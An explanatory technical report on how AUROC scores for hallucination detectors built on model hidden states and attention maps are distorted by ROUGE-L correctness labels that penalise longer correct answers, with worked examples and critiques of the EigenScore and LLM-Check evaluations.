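# Answer length and faulty correctness labels in the evaluation of hallucination detectors that read a model's internal states

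## How a hallucination detector is scored, and how answer length enters the labels

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and some of that text is fluent but false. Researchers call such output a hallucination. A hallucination detector gives each answer a score, with a higher score meaning the answer is more likely to be false, so that a person or program can withhold high-scoring answers. Some detectors need only the text. They sample several answers to the same question and measure how much the answers disagree. Others read the model's internal states, which are its hidden states (the vectors it computes for each token at each layer) and its attention maps (the tables of weights that set how much each token draws on the tokens before it). Researchers hope these internal states contain signs of error that the text does not show.

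To score a hallucination detector, researchers run it on a question-answering dataset, mark each answer as correct or hallucinated, and measure how well the detector's numbers separate the two groups. Marking thousands of answers by hand is slow and expensive, so a program usually does it. For several years, the usual program compared the answer's words with those of a short reference answer. Long answers do badly in that comparison even when they are right, and much of the dispute over these detectors is about this flaw.

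### From a question to an AUROC

Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, ran a typical version of the procedure. They took 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, a dataset of real Google queries with short reference answers, and several thousand more from two other standard datasets, TriviaQA and SQuAD. Two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, answered each question under a prompt that asked for brevity. Each model gave one answer at a temperature of 0.1, where it nearly always picks the most likely next token. This answer received the correctness label, "correct" or "hallucinated", against which every detector was scored. Each model also gave ten answers at temperature 1.0, where its choices are more random, for the detectors that compare several samples. Each detector then reduced its input to one number per question.

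The reference answer plays no part in that last step. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) note in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* that a whole group of published detectors use only the model's own outputs or internals, and that the reference is used only to build the labels. Other details vary between papers. For example, Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024), in *Semantic Density*, label every distinct answer among ten samples, while Janiak and colleagues label one.

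The usual summary of a detector's performance is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of hallucinations caught against the share of correct answers wrongly flagged, as the cut-off on the detector's scores varies. Equivalently, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. To calculate it, one can compare every hallucinated answer with every correct answer and take the fraction of pairs in which the hallucinated one scores higher, counting a tie as half. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so a detector can use any scale.

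Here are five invented answers, with scores from an invented detector.

| Question | Reference | Model's answer | Words | Detector score | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Canada? | Ottawa | The capital of Canada is Ottawa | 6 | 0.20 | correct |
| When did the Bastille fall? | 14 July 1789 | 14 July 1799 | 3 | 0.70 | wrong |
| Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | George Eliot | George Eliot | 2 | 0.10 | correct |
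| What is Saturn's largest moon? | Titan | The largest moon of Saturn is Rhea | 7 | 0.60 | wrong |
| What is the symbol for gold? | Au | The chemical symbol for the element gold is Au | 9 | 0.65 | correct |

Two wrong answers and three correct ones make six pairs. The Bastille answer, at 0.70, scores above all three correct answers, so three pairs are in the right order. The Saturn answer, at 0.60, scores above the Ottawa and Eliot answers but below the one about gold, so two more are. The AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83, about the same as a good published detector's.

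That calculation used the correct labels in the last column. In a real experiment, a labelling program fills in that column, and its errors can change the AUROC even though the detector is the same.

### The length rule inside ROUGE-L

The labelling program in question is usually ROUGE-L with a threshold. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, introduced the ROUGE measures to grade machine-written summaries against summaries that people had written; the name stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. ROUGE-L looks for the longest common subsequence of two texts, that is, the longest list of words that occur in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Write L for the number of words in that list, n for the number of words in the model's answer and r for the number in the reference. Then

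- precision P = L/n, the share of the answer that matches;
- recall R = L/r, the share of the reference that the answer covers;
- F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which simplifies to 2L/(n + r).

Papers on hallucination detectors nearly always use the F1 version. They count an answer as correct if its F1 exceeds a threshold t, and as a hallucination otherwise. In this report, "overlap label" means a label assigned this way.

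If the answer is right and contains the whole reference, then L = r and F1 = 2r/(n + r), so for a given reference the score depends only on the answer's length. F1 is at least t only when n ≤ r(2 − t)/t. The answer can be at most about 5.7 times as long as the reference at a threshold of 0.3, three times as long at 0.5, and less than twice as long at 0.7.

Most reference answers in these datasets are a name, a date or a short phrase, so a few extra words can push a correct answer below the threshold. With the reference "Ottawa", the answer "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" has n = 6 and r = 1, so F1 = 2/7 = 0.286. At a threshold of 0.3, it is labelled a hallucination because it is a full sentence. Janiak and colleagues give a similar case, in which a twelve-word sentence correctly dates *Pride and Prejudice* to 1813 and the reference is "1813", so F1 = 2/13, or 0.15. They report that low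 scores for correct but longer answers like this are the most frequent kind of ROUGE error in their data.

The same expression also limits how high a long answer can score. L can never exceed r, so an answer of n words can score at most 2r/(n + r), whatever it contains. Once the answer is long enough that this maximum falls below the threshold, it is always labeled a hallucination. This explains why answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3 in the same paper. A hundred tokens is very roughly 75 English words, and a 75-word answer could pass only if the reference had at least 14 words. With a 14-word reference, it would have to match every word.

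Overlap labels can also mark wrong answers as correct. If the reference is "14 July 1789" and the answer is "14 July 1799", two of the three words match, so F1 is 4/6 = 0.67 and the answer counts as correct at a threshold of either 0.3 or 0.5. Janiak and colleagues give a real example, in which "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes". This error can occur only when the reference has more than one word, since a wrong one-word answer shares nothing with a one-word reference. The answer must also be short, because the ceiling that length puts on F1 applies to wrong answers too. Both kinds of error therefore associate longer answers with the hallucination label, since long correct answers are labelled as hallucinations and short wrong answers are labelled as correct.

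On the same five answers, ROUGE-L gives the Ottawa answer 0.29, the Bastille answer 0.67, George Eliot 1, Saturn 0 and gold 0.20. A threshold of 0.3 therefore labels Ottawa, Saturn and gold as hallucinations, and three of the five labels are wrong. The detector that had an AUROC of 0.83 puts each of these three above George Eliot and below the Bastille answer, so it now ranks three of the six pairs correctly, which is chance. A detector that only counts words also ranks three of the six pairs correctly on the true labels. On the ROUGE-L labels it ranks all six correctly, for an AUROC of 1, because the three supposed hallucinations have 6, 7 and 9 words and the two supposedly correct answers have 3 and 2.

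The five answers were constructed to exaggerate the effect, which is milder in real data. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that the same mechanism applies to any factor that influences both the detector's scores and the errors in the labels.

How many labels this affects depends heavily on how the model phrases its answers. When Mistral answered the NQ-Open questions with no examples in the prompt, Janiak and colleagues found 7.8% of its answers correct by ROUGE-L at 0.3 and 39.0% correct by a language model that compared each answer with the reference. The prompt had asked for the briefest possible answer, so an instruction alone did not solve the problem. With five short worked examples in the prompt, the figures were 20.9% and 35.8%. With the same examples, Llama's figures were close, at 28.1% and 29.2%.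 On SQuAD with examples, Llama scored higher by ROUGE-L than by the language model, 22.0% against 18.3%. A fivefold gap in accuracy is strong evidence that the labels are unsound. Near-agreement is only weak evidence that they are sound, because two totals can match while the individual labels differ.

The rule looked reasonable in the setting where it was introduced. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) counted an answer as correct when its ROUGE-L exceeded 0.3. It tested OPT models, which had no chat training, and its prompts included earlier questions with answers in the dataset's own style, which such models tend to imitate. Kuhn and colleagues graded 200 answers by hand and found that the automatic label was right for 96% on TriviaQA and 89% on CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions about a passage. Santilli and colleagues note that word-overlap measures in general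 were first used on systems trained to answer in the format of the references, and that a chat model answering without examples may not follow that format. Later papers kept the threshold, often without the conditions under which it had been checked.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar remarked early on that longer answers may well be more uncertain when the goal is to match a short reference exactly, as in TriviaQA. They were discussing when to divide log-probabilities by answer length, but the remark applies equally to the correctness labels.

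### Other sources of labels

Exact match is the strictest alternative, since it requires the answer to equal the reference. It also has the worst length problem, because any added word makes the answer count as wrong. ROUGE-1 and the F1 score from the SQuAD benchmark are closely related to ROUGE-L, but they count shared words and ignore word order. They penalise extra words much as ROUGE-L does.

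One could also drop precision and use only ROUGE-L recall, L/r. This formula doesn't include the length of the answer, and "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" scores a full 1. But as Santilli and colleagues point out, an answer that lists several wrong candidates along with the right one, such as "Toronto, Montreal or Ottawa", also scores 1.

Embedding similarity uses a separate, smaller model to turn the answer and the reference into vectors, and counts the answer as correct when the cosine of the angle between the vectors exceeds a threshold. This can credit a paraphrase that shares no words with the reference, but the similarity between a full sentence and a bare name can fall below the threshold even when they agree. A related method uses a natural language inference model, a classifier trained to decide whether one text follows from another, to check whether the reference supports the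 answer.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to decide whether an answer is correct, usually given the reference answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, gave GPT-4 the question, the expected answer and the proposed answer, and asked whether the two answers mean the same in the context of the question, yes or no. They did this because they had moved to sentence-length answers, which averaged 96 characters. For short phrases they still used SQuAD F1 with a threshold of 0.5. They write that this measure "fails" for sentences because the overlap with a short reference is always too small. The three researchers who set the 0.3 rule in *Semantic Uncertainty* also worked on this paper, so they had given up on word overlap for long answers by mid-2024, though others kept using it.

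Using a model as the judge also involves choices, such as how to treat refusals. Janiak and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort answers into correct, incorrect and refused, and then counted refusals as hallucinations. This matters because Llama refused 692 of the NQ-Open questions, nearly a fifth of them, when the prompt contained examples. A detector can therefore improve its score by recognising answers like "I don't have enough information", which are neither false nor short.

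Human annotation is the standard for checking other labelling methods, but its labels also depend on the instructions annotators receive. Santilli and colleagues collected four ratings for each of 450 answers and told raters to ignore their own knowledge and decide only whether the answer was equivalent to the reference. Valjakka and colleagues had 900 answers labelled for factual correctness and let annotators consult outside sources when the reference did not settle a claim. If a model gives the right name but adds a false date that the reference does not mention, the answer could well pass under the guidelines of Santilli and colleagues, which allow extra detail as long as the meaning stays the same and nothing contradicts it. Under those of Valjakka and colleagues, the false date makes the answer a hallucination.

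### The thresholds in use

Published papers agree much more on using ROUGE-L than on the threshold for counting an answer as correct. *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) raised the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 and put results for 0.3 in an appendix. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the hidden-state detector EigenScore, also required a score above 0.5. Qiu and Miikkulainen used 0.3 for their main results and also tested thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2024) reported results at 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 for both ROUGE-L and ROUGE-1.

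These thresholds set very different limits on answer length. When the reference is one word, a correct answer can have up to nineteen words at a threshold of 0.1, five at 0.3, and one at 1.0. At 0.5, the limit depends on whether a score of exactly 0.5 passes. "It is Ottawa" scores exactly 0.5, so it fails in *INSIDE*, which requires more than 0.5. It passes under the "at least 0.5" rule that Valjakka and colleagues found in another paper on internal representations, by Yin and colleagues.

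Embedding similarity has no agreed threshold either. Duan and colleagues set it at 0.5 and Chen and colleagues at 0.9. They used different encoders, so the two numbers are not on the same scale, and a reader cannot tell from them which rule is stricter.

Even papers that audit these protocols misreport some thresholds and their sources. The survey table of Santilli and colleagues lists a threshold of 0.5 for Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, who used 0.3, and 0.3 for the SQuAD score of Farquhar and colleagues, who used 0.5. Janiak and colleagues cite the 2024 paper by Farquhar and colleagues for the 0.3 threshold on ROUGE-L, which comes from the 2023 paper by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar. These errors don't change the audits' findings, but they suggest that researchers have repeated these numbers without checking them carefully.

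The threshold's effect on the AUROC varies by dataset. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar tested their detector, semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out the answers are across the groups. On TriviaQA, switching from ROUGE-L at 0.3 to exact match lowered the model's measured accuracy from 50.6% to 39.4% but left the AUROC at 0.828. On CoQA, where answers vary more in length and wording, the same change lowered the AUROC from 0.767 to 0.675.

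Chen and colleagues also used CoQA, but with LLaMA-7B, and stricter labels improved their results. As the ROUGE-L threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.7, the AUROC of EigenScore rose from 0.764 to 0.808 to 0.835. The AUROC of the detectors they compared it with also rose, by between 0.03 and 0.07. They take this to mean that detectors score better under a more rigorous measure of correctness. Qiu and Miikkulainen found that their own method generally improved as the threshold rose, while most of the methods they compared it with got worse. They suggested that checking answers more accurately, for example with a capable language model, might increase their method's advantage.

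That reading assumes that a higher threshold makes the labels more accurate. A higher threshold does limit length more tightly. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 cuts the longest answer that can be labeled correct from 5.7 times the length of the reference to 1.9 times. A detector that finds real errors could score better under the stricter rule, because partly right answers are no longer labeled correct. So could a detector whose scores simply rise with answer length, because more of the long correct answers are now labeled as hallucinations. The threshold sweeps cannot distinguish between these explanations, because they use the same kind of label at every threshold.

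Wrong answers may really be longer than right ones, for example because a model that lacks the fact pads its reply. Some of what a length-sensitive detector picks up would then be real evidence of error, and discarding everything related to length would discard that evidence too. So a high AUROC on overlap labels doesn't show whether the detector is finding errors or just long answers.

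## The original claims: EigenScore on overlap labels, LLM-Check on human annotations

The later re-evaluations centre on two methods from 2024. EigenScore, the hidden-state detector in *INSIDE*, compares several answers to the same question. *INSIDE* tested it on short question answering with automatic labels, and most of its AUROCs fell between 0.75 and 0.85. LLM-Check needs only one answer and was tested mainly on longer texts that people had annotated. Its hidden-state score did much worse there, with AUROCs mostly between 0.54 and 0.60.

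### How EigenScore works

A language model tends to answer a question the same way each time if it has learned the fact well, and to vary its answers if it has not. Several older detectors measure this consistency by comparing the texts of sampled answers. EigenScore compares their hidden states, on the theory that answers with the same meaning have similar hidden states even when the wording differs. The calculation has five steps.

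1. Sample K answers to the question. Chen and colleagues used K = 10 and a temperature of 0.5.
2. For each answer, take the hidden state of its last token at the model's middle layer. This vector of d numbers stands for the whole answer. Put the K vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix Z.
3. Subtract from each vector the mean of its own d entries, then take the dot product of every pair of vectors. This gives the K × K matrix Σ = ZᵀJZ, where J is the matrix that does the subtraction.
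4. Add α = 0.001 to each diagonal entry of Σ, so that no eigenvalue is zero.
5. Average the logarithms of the K eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_K:

EigenScore = (1/K) log det(Σ + αI) = (1/K) Σᵢ log λᵢ

The eigenvalues measure how far the answer vectors spread in each of K perpendicular directions. Ten identical answers all lie along one direction, so they produce one large eigenvalue and nine equal to 0.001. In one example, LLaMA-7B was asked who had won the most Stanley Cups and answered "the detroit red wings" all ten times. The right answer is the Montreal Canadiens. The large eigenvalue was 5.24 and the EigenScore was −2.63, about the lowest value in the paper's examples. EigenScore and other detectors that rely on disagreement between samples can't catch an error that the model repeats consistently.

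For a question about where the body absorbs iron, the samples included "in the liver", "small intestine" and "fat". Seven eigenvalues were above the floor of 0.001, and the score was −1.40. The printed scores use base-10 logarithms, although the formula doesn't specify a base. Natural logarithms would give −6.05 for the Red Wings example. The implementation in LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.eigenscore* follows the same steps with natural logarithms. The choice of base multiplies every score by the same constant, so it doesn't change the AUROC.

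Each eigenvalue at the floor contributes −3 to the sum before averaging, while even the largest in these examples contributes only about +0.7. EigenScore is therefore close to a count of the distinct directions the ten answers occupy. The highest score among the printed examples, −1.05, belongs to a question about where Canada's Highway of Heroes starts and ends. The sampled answers disagree about the places, and most are wrong. They are also the longest in the set, mostly whole clauses such as "it starts in toronto and ends in ottawa", and longer answers have more ways to differ. One example isn't enough to tell whether the disagreement about places or the length raised the score.

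*INSIDE* also proposes feature clipping, which caps unusually large or small values in the hidden states at thresholds taken from 3,000 recent tokens. The clipping is meant to make overconfident models vary their answers more.

### EigenScore's results

The tests used three models without chat training (LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B) and four question-answering datasets: CoQA, SQuAD, TriviaQA and the same 3,610 Natural Questions items that Janiak and colleagues later used. The main results use both of the paper's label rules, ROUGE-L above 0.5 and embedding similarity above 0.9, and an appendix uses exact match.

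The main baselines were perplexity (how improbable an answer's tokens were under the model, on average), length-normalised entropy (the same quantity averaged over several samples) and lexical similarity (the average ROUGE-L between pairs of samples). The table gives AUROCs for LLaMA-7B, with the best baseline in each case.

| Dataset | EigenScore, ROUGE-L labels | Best baseline | EigenScore, similarity labels | Best baseline | EigenScore, exact match | Best baseline |
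|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.808 | 0.778 | 0.804 | 0.748 | 0.830 | 0.761 |
| SQuAD | 0.812 | 0.764 | 0.815 | 0.749 | 0.839 | 0.769 |
| Natural Questions | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.765 | 0.740 | 0.801 | 0.758 |
| TriviaQA | 0.829 | 0.840 | 0.827 | 0.836 | 0.824 | 0.834 |

Lexical similarity was the best baseline in nine of the twelve comparisons. EigenScore beat it by 0.01 to 0.05 on ROUGE-L labels, except on TriviaQA, where EigenScore scored slightly lower. Results were similar for the other two models. EigenScore's widest lead in the main results was 0.089, for OPT-6.7B on SQuAD with similarity labels. One of its narrowest, 0.002 over perplexity, was also for OPT-6.7B, on Natural Questions with ROUGE-L labels.

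Part of EigenScore's lead comes from feature clipping, which was used for EigenScore but not for the baselines in the main table. On CoQA with similarity labels, clipping raised EigenScore from 0.793 to 0.804 and lexical similarity from 0.748 to 0.766. When both methods use clipping, the lead is 0.038 instead of 0.056. With nearly 8,000 questions, that is still a real difference if the labels are sound.

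An appendix compares EigenScore with stronger methods on CoQA. With five samples from LLaMA-7B and ROUGE-L labels, EigenScore scored 0.757, compared with 0.729 for SelfCheckGPT (which checks an answer against other samples) and 0.682 for semantic entropy. With similarity labels, its lead over the next-best method shrank to 0.008. The figures for two of the three competing methods, including semantic entropy, came from the paper by Duan and colleagues rather than a new run.

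Chen and colleagues note that reference answers are relatively long in CoQA and SQuAD but usually one or two words in TriviaQA, and they attribute the close results on TriviaQA to the simplicity of its answers. EigenScore's lead was also larger under exact match, which penalizes extra words most, than under ROUGE-L. Like the gains under stricter thresholds, both results are equally consistent with EigenScore detecting real errors and with it tracking answer length. However, the sampled answers in the printed examples are mostly a few words long, so the labels may have been less distorted here than in later work with models that give longer answers.

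Even short answers caused trouble, though. The paper marks its examples as hallucinated or not, and some of those marks contradict the ROUGE-L rule. It treats "britain" as a correct answer to the question of who the United States won independence from. The reference is "the British Empire", which shares no word with the answer, so ROUGE-L is 0. It treats "in the small intestine" as a hallucination where the reference is "in the duodenum". Those two share "in the", which is enough for a ROUGE-L of 0.57 and a label of correct. (The duodenum is part of the small intestine, so a lenient human grader might have agreed with that label.)

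*INSIDE* has no length baseline, meaning a detector that uses only the number of tokens. To keep length from distorting a score, it divides log-probabilities by length, on the grounds that shorter sequences generally have lower perplexity, but it does not examine whether length also affects the labels. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025), which proposes another hidden-state detector, still uses the ROUGE-L rule and counts an answer as correct at 0.5 or more.

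### An early objection to the labels

Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024) criticised these labels within months in *LLM-Check*, arguing that several hallucinated words can enter an answer without changing its ROUGE-L much. They contrasted *INSIDE* with other work that generally relies on human annotation.

Sriramanan and colleagues' objection to ROUGE-L is right about long texts. A 40-word passage that matches its 40-word reference except for two wrong words has a ROUGE-L of 0.95, even if those words are the date and the place. The objection fits short answers less well, because it is about false text that passes as correct, and in the data of *The Illusion of Progress* ROUGE more often marks correct text as false. Sriramanan and colleagues didn't mention the length problem.

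### Two scores from a single answer

LLM-Check is a group of detectors that each score a single finished answer. A model reads the prompt and the answer in one pass, and the detector computes a score from the model's internal states. This model can be different from the one that wrote the answer. For example, Llama-2-7B can be used to score a text by GPT-4. Sriramanan and colleagues reason that a model often produces the true version of a statement in some of its samples, so its internal states should differ when it reads a false version.

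**Hidden Score.** Let m be the number of tokens in the prompt and the answer together. At a chosen layer, each token has a hidden state of d numbers, and these form the columns of a d × m matrix H. If σ₁, …, σ_m are the singular values of H, then

Hidden Score = (1/m) log det(HᵀH) = (2/m) Σᵢ log σᵢ

The determinant grows with the volume that the token vectors span, so the score is high when the vectors are long and point in many different directions. *LLM-Check* divides by m, which is meant to remove "the explicit dependence on input-length". It reports no noticeable difference from centring the matrix first, as *INSIDE* does.

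EigenScore and the Hidden Score both take the logarithm of a determinant, but they measure different things. EigenScore measures disagreement between sampled answers. Its matrix has one row and column per answer, so it is always 10 × 10 in the main experiments. The Hidden Score's matrix has one row and column per token, so its size depends on the length of the text.

**Attention Score.** Each layer of the model has several attention heads, and each head produces an m × m attention map. Row j of the map contains the weights that token j gives to itself and to earlier tokens. Later tokens get no weight, so every entry above the diagonal is zero, and the determinant of such a matrix is the product of its diagonal entries. No eigenvalue calculation is needed. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) gives the full formula for a layer with n heads:

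Attention Score = (1/(mn)) Σᵢ Σⱼ log Aⁱⱼⱼ

Here Aⁱⱼⱼ is the attention weight from token j to itself in head i. The score can't exceed zero, and a higher score means that tokens attend more to themselves. The average on the FAVA dataset, described below, was around −5, which corresponds to a typical self-weight of about 0.7%. Hallucinated texts tend to score higher.

Sriramanan and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of a paragraph about a television special on a dinosaur fossil. The special is called "The Ballad of Big Al" in the true version and "The Song of Big Al" in the false one. Over the tokens of the title, the mean log self-weight is −5.85 in the true version and −5.42 in the false one. They picked a pair with the same total number of tokens so that length could not explain the difference. They add that the pattern also holds for responses of different lengths, and call the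 division by length a key advantage of the method, but give no supporting figures.

### Human annotations and lower scores

The main test used FAVA, a collection of annotated passages. In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) gave 200 requests for information to ChatGPT and two Llama 2 chat models, and had 20 trained students mark the errors in the answers. The two students who annotated each answer agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a sentence contained an error, and 60.3% of the time on its exact type. These labels don't depend on a short reference answer, so a correct passage can't be marked wrong just because it is long.

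LLM-Check's other main source was the summaries in *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024). Two annotators marked hallucinations in each of the dataset's nearly 18,000 responses, which six models had written from supplied documents. The annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses. A detail that the documents didn't support counted as a hallucination even if it might be true, so the labels measure faithfulness to a source more than truth.

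The table shows AUROCs, with perplexity for comparison.

| Texts | Scoring model | Hidden Score | Attention Score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA, annotated | Llama-2-7B | 0.584 | 0.723 | 0.532 |
| FAVA, annotated | Vicuna-7B | 0.582 | 0.717 | 0.540 |
| FAVA, annotated | Llama-3-8B | 0.571 | 0.682 | 0.532 |
| RAGTruth, by Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B | 0.541 | 0.542 | 0.537 |
| RAGTruth, by Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-7B | 0.597 | 0.601 | 0.525 |
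| RAGTruth, by Llama-2-70B | Llama-2-7B | 0.593 | 0.600 | 0.570 |
| RAGTruth, by GPT-4 | Llama-2-7B | 0.619 | 0.635 | 0.521 |
| RAGTruth, by Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | 0.537 | 0.554 | 0.521 |
| FAVA, inserted errors | Llama-2-7B | 0.514 | 0.696 | 0.742 |

The Attention Score did well on FAVA, and the Hidden Score was only a little better than chance. The FAVA set had 167 passages with hallucinations and 167 without, so the standard error of an AUROC near 0.58 is about 0.03. The Hidden Score is probably above chance there, but it can't be distinguished from the 0.590 the paper reports for *INSIDE*. The paper gives no error bars because, it says, the scores are the same on every run. That is true but ignores the uncertainty from having so few passages.

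Some of the other numbers are also questionable. The highest RAGTruth figures, those for GPT-4, appear to be based on only 27 hallucinated summaries, since every detection rate in that column is a multiple of 1/27. The perplexity and entropy AUROCs for Llama-3 on FAVA match those for Llama-2 to the hundredth of a percentage point, which looks like a copying mistake.

EigenScore's drop from about 0.8 to the 0.590 for *INSIDE* on FAVA is little evidence of what happens when human labels replace ROUGE-L, because much else changed too. Sriramanan and colleagues ran EigenScore on 20 new answers per prompt, which they generated with GPT-3, but the passages that annotators had labelled came from ChatGPT and Llama 2. EigenScore therefore measured how much GPT-3's answers varied, while the label recorded whether another model's passage contained an error. The texts were also much longer than the answers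 in *INSIDE*.

The Hidden Score did better on some kinds of error, reaching 0.805 on passages with invented entities and 0.679 on those with a wrong name, date or similar detail. It beat the Attention Score on both. These subsets overlap only partly with the main set of 334 passages, as the second alone has 374. The Hidden Score reached 0.563 on subjective statements.

The last row of the table comes from 250 pairs of passages in FAVA's synthetic training data, where a language model had inserted errors into correct text. Both passages in a pair answer the same prompt and share most of their wording. On these pairs, the Hidden Score was at chance and the Attention Score reached 0.696, lower than both perplexity and entropy. The pairs do not fully control for length, because some of the inserted errors are whole extra sentences.

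*D-Score* (2026), which proposes a rival hidden-state score, lists the same Hidden Score figures for FAVA and extends the RAGTruth test to two more models. The Hidden Score got 0.550 with Llama-3-8B and 0.519 with Vicuna-7B.

For both scores, LLM-Check reports only the results from the model's best layer, chosen on the same data used to compute those results. On FAVA with Llama-2-7B, the best layer was 20 for the Hidden Score and 21 for the Attention Score. For passages with unverifiable claims, the best Attention Score came from layer 5. Picking the best of 32 results inflates a score, especially when the results vary a lot. The Hidden Score was stable across layers, so it gained little. The Attention Score varied widely, so its 0.723 is probably somewhat optimistic. LLM-Check does show that samples of as few as five pairs rank the layers roughly as the full set does, and that layers 19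 to 23 are all close to the best. But those samples came from the same passages, so this isn't a test on new data.

LLM-Check has no length baseline either, and it needs one even though its labels come from human annotators. On both FAVA and RAGTruth, LLM-Check counted a text as hallucinated if it contained any marked error, so longer texts were more likely to get that label. If each sentence had an independent 5% chance of containing an error, 23% of five-sentence passages would be labelled hallucinated, and 64% of twenty-sentence passages. Niu and colleagues found more hallucinated spans in longer responses. A detector that only counted tokens might therefore have scored above chance on these labels too, this time because longer texts do contain more errors. Without a length baseline, we can't tell how close a token count would have come to the Attention Score's 0.723.

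Sriramanan and colleagues never tested the Hidden Score on short question answering with ROUGE-L labels, so they never claimed a high AUROC there. *The Illusion of Progress* later evaluated a log-determinant detector from LLM-Check on such data, and both the ROUGE-L figure and the figure under better labels were new. A drop from the first figure to the second shows how the labels affected the detector's measured AUROC, but it doesn't overturn a result in the original paper.

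## Shared length bias in detectors and labels: the proof and test by Santilli et al.

Fadeeva and colleagues (2023), who presented the LM-Polygraph toolkit, and Farquhar and colleagues (2024), who wrote about semantic entropy, disagreed about which hallucination detectors work best. *On a Spurious Interaction Between Uncertainty Scores and Answer Evaluation Metrics* (Santilli, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared the two evaluation protocols and traced the disagreement to answer length. One protocol used overlap labels and the other an LLM judge, and the overlap labels favoured detectors whose scores rise with length. Santilli and colleagues (2025) work out when faulty labels favour some detectors over others, and compare several labelling methods against human ratings. The problem is mutual bias, in which the detector's scores and the errors in the labels both depend on length.

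### Label errors unrelated to the score

Suppose a detector has a true AUROC of A, the value it would get if every label were right. An experiment with imperfect labels measures something else, M, which is the probability that an answer labelled hallucinated scores higher than an answer labelled correct. Two numbers describe the quality of the labels:

- a is the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct;
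- b is the share of answers labelled hallucinated that really are hallucinated.

(The paper calls these the true positive rate and true negative rate, names that usually mean something else.)

The first case in the proof assumes that no two answers get the same score, and that label errors are independent of the score once we know whether the answer is correct. The second assumption implies that mislabelled correct answers have the same average score as the other correct answers, and likewise for wrong answers.

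Now draw one answer labelled correct and one labelled hallucinated. Either label may be wrong, which gives four kinds of pair.

| Answer labelled correct | Answer labelled hallucinated | Share of pairs | Chance that the second scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| really correct | really hallucinated | ab | A |
| really correct | really correct | a(1 − b) | 0.5 |
| really hallucinated | really hallucinated | (1 − a)b | 0.5 |
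| really hallucinated | really correct | (1 − a)(1 − b) | 1 − A |

In the middle rows, both answers are of the same kind, so neither is more likely to score higher. In the last row, both labels are wrong and the comparison runs backwards. Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

M = abA + ½a(1 − b) + ½(1 − a)b + (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − A)

Santilli and colleagues leave it in this form, but collecting the terms in A makes it much easier to read:

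M = 0.5 + (a + b − 1)(A − 0.5)

The factor a + b − 1 depends only on the labels, so it is the same for every detector. If a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, the factor is 0.7, and two detectors with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 would have measured AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.64. Both move towards 0.5, but their order stays the same as long as a + b is more than 1, meaning the labels are better than chance. The gap between the detectors shrinks, so it takes more questions to tell them apart.

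Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) separately reached the same result in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* for labels that flip at random with probability p. Their formula, M = (1 − 2p)A + p, is the one above with a = b = 1 − p, which holds when the two classes are the same size. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits Menon and colleagues (2015) with the parallel finding that training a classifier to maximise AUROC on corrupted labels leads to the same optimum as training on clean ones.

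### Label errors that follow the score

The second case drops the independence assumption. Suppose the labelling rule tends to mark a correct answer as hallucinated when the detector gives it a high score, and to mark a wrong answer as correct when the score is low. Then all four probabilities in the last column go up, and M is higher than the formula gives. If the errors follow the opposite pattern, M is lower. The size of this change depends on the detector, so the ranking of detectors can change.

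A worked example has 100 answers, 50 correct and 50 wrong, with half of each group long and half short. The detector is a length baseline that scores long answers high and short ones low. Length is unrelated to correctness here, so the detector's AUROC against the true labels is 0.5, counting ties as half. The labelling rule marks the 25 long correct answers as hallucinations and labels the other 75 answers correctly.

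That leaves 25 answers labelled correct, all of them short. The other 75 are labelled hallucinations, and 50 of those are long. Every long answer scores higher than every short one, and short answers tie with each other, so the measured AUROC is 50/75 + ½ × 25/75 = 0.83.

Here a is 1 and b is 2/3, so only the first two rows of the earlier table occur. In two thirds of the pairs, both labels are right, and the chance that the second answer scores higher rises from 0.5 to 0.75 because every correct answer with the right label is short. In the remaining third, a short correct answer is paired with a long correct answer that has the wrong label. The long one always scores higher, so the same chance rises from 0.5 to 1.

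Other detectors get different results on the same labels. If a detector's scores are unrelated to length, the formula from the first case applies, with a factor of 2/3.

| Detector | True AUROC | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Scores long answers higher | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Scores short answers higher | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Good detector, unrelated to length | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Perfect detector, unrelated to length | 1.00 | 0.83 |

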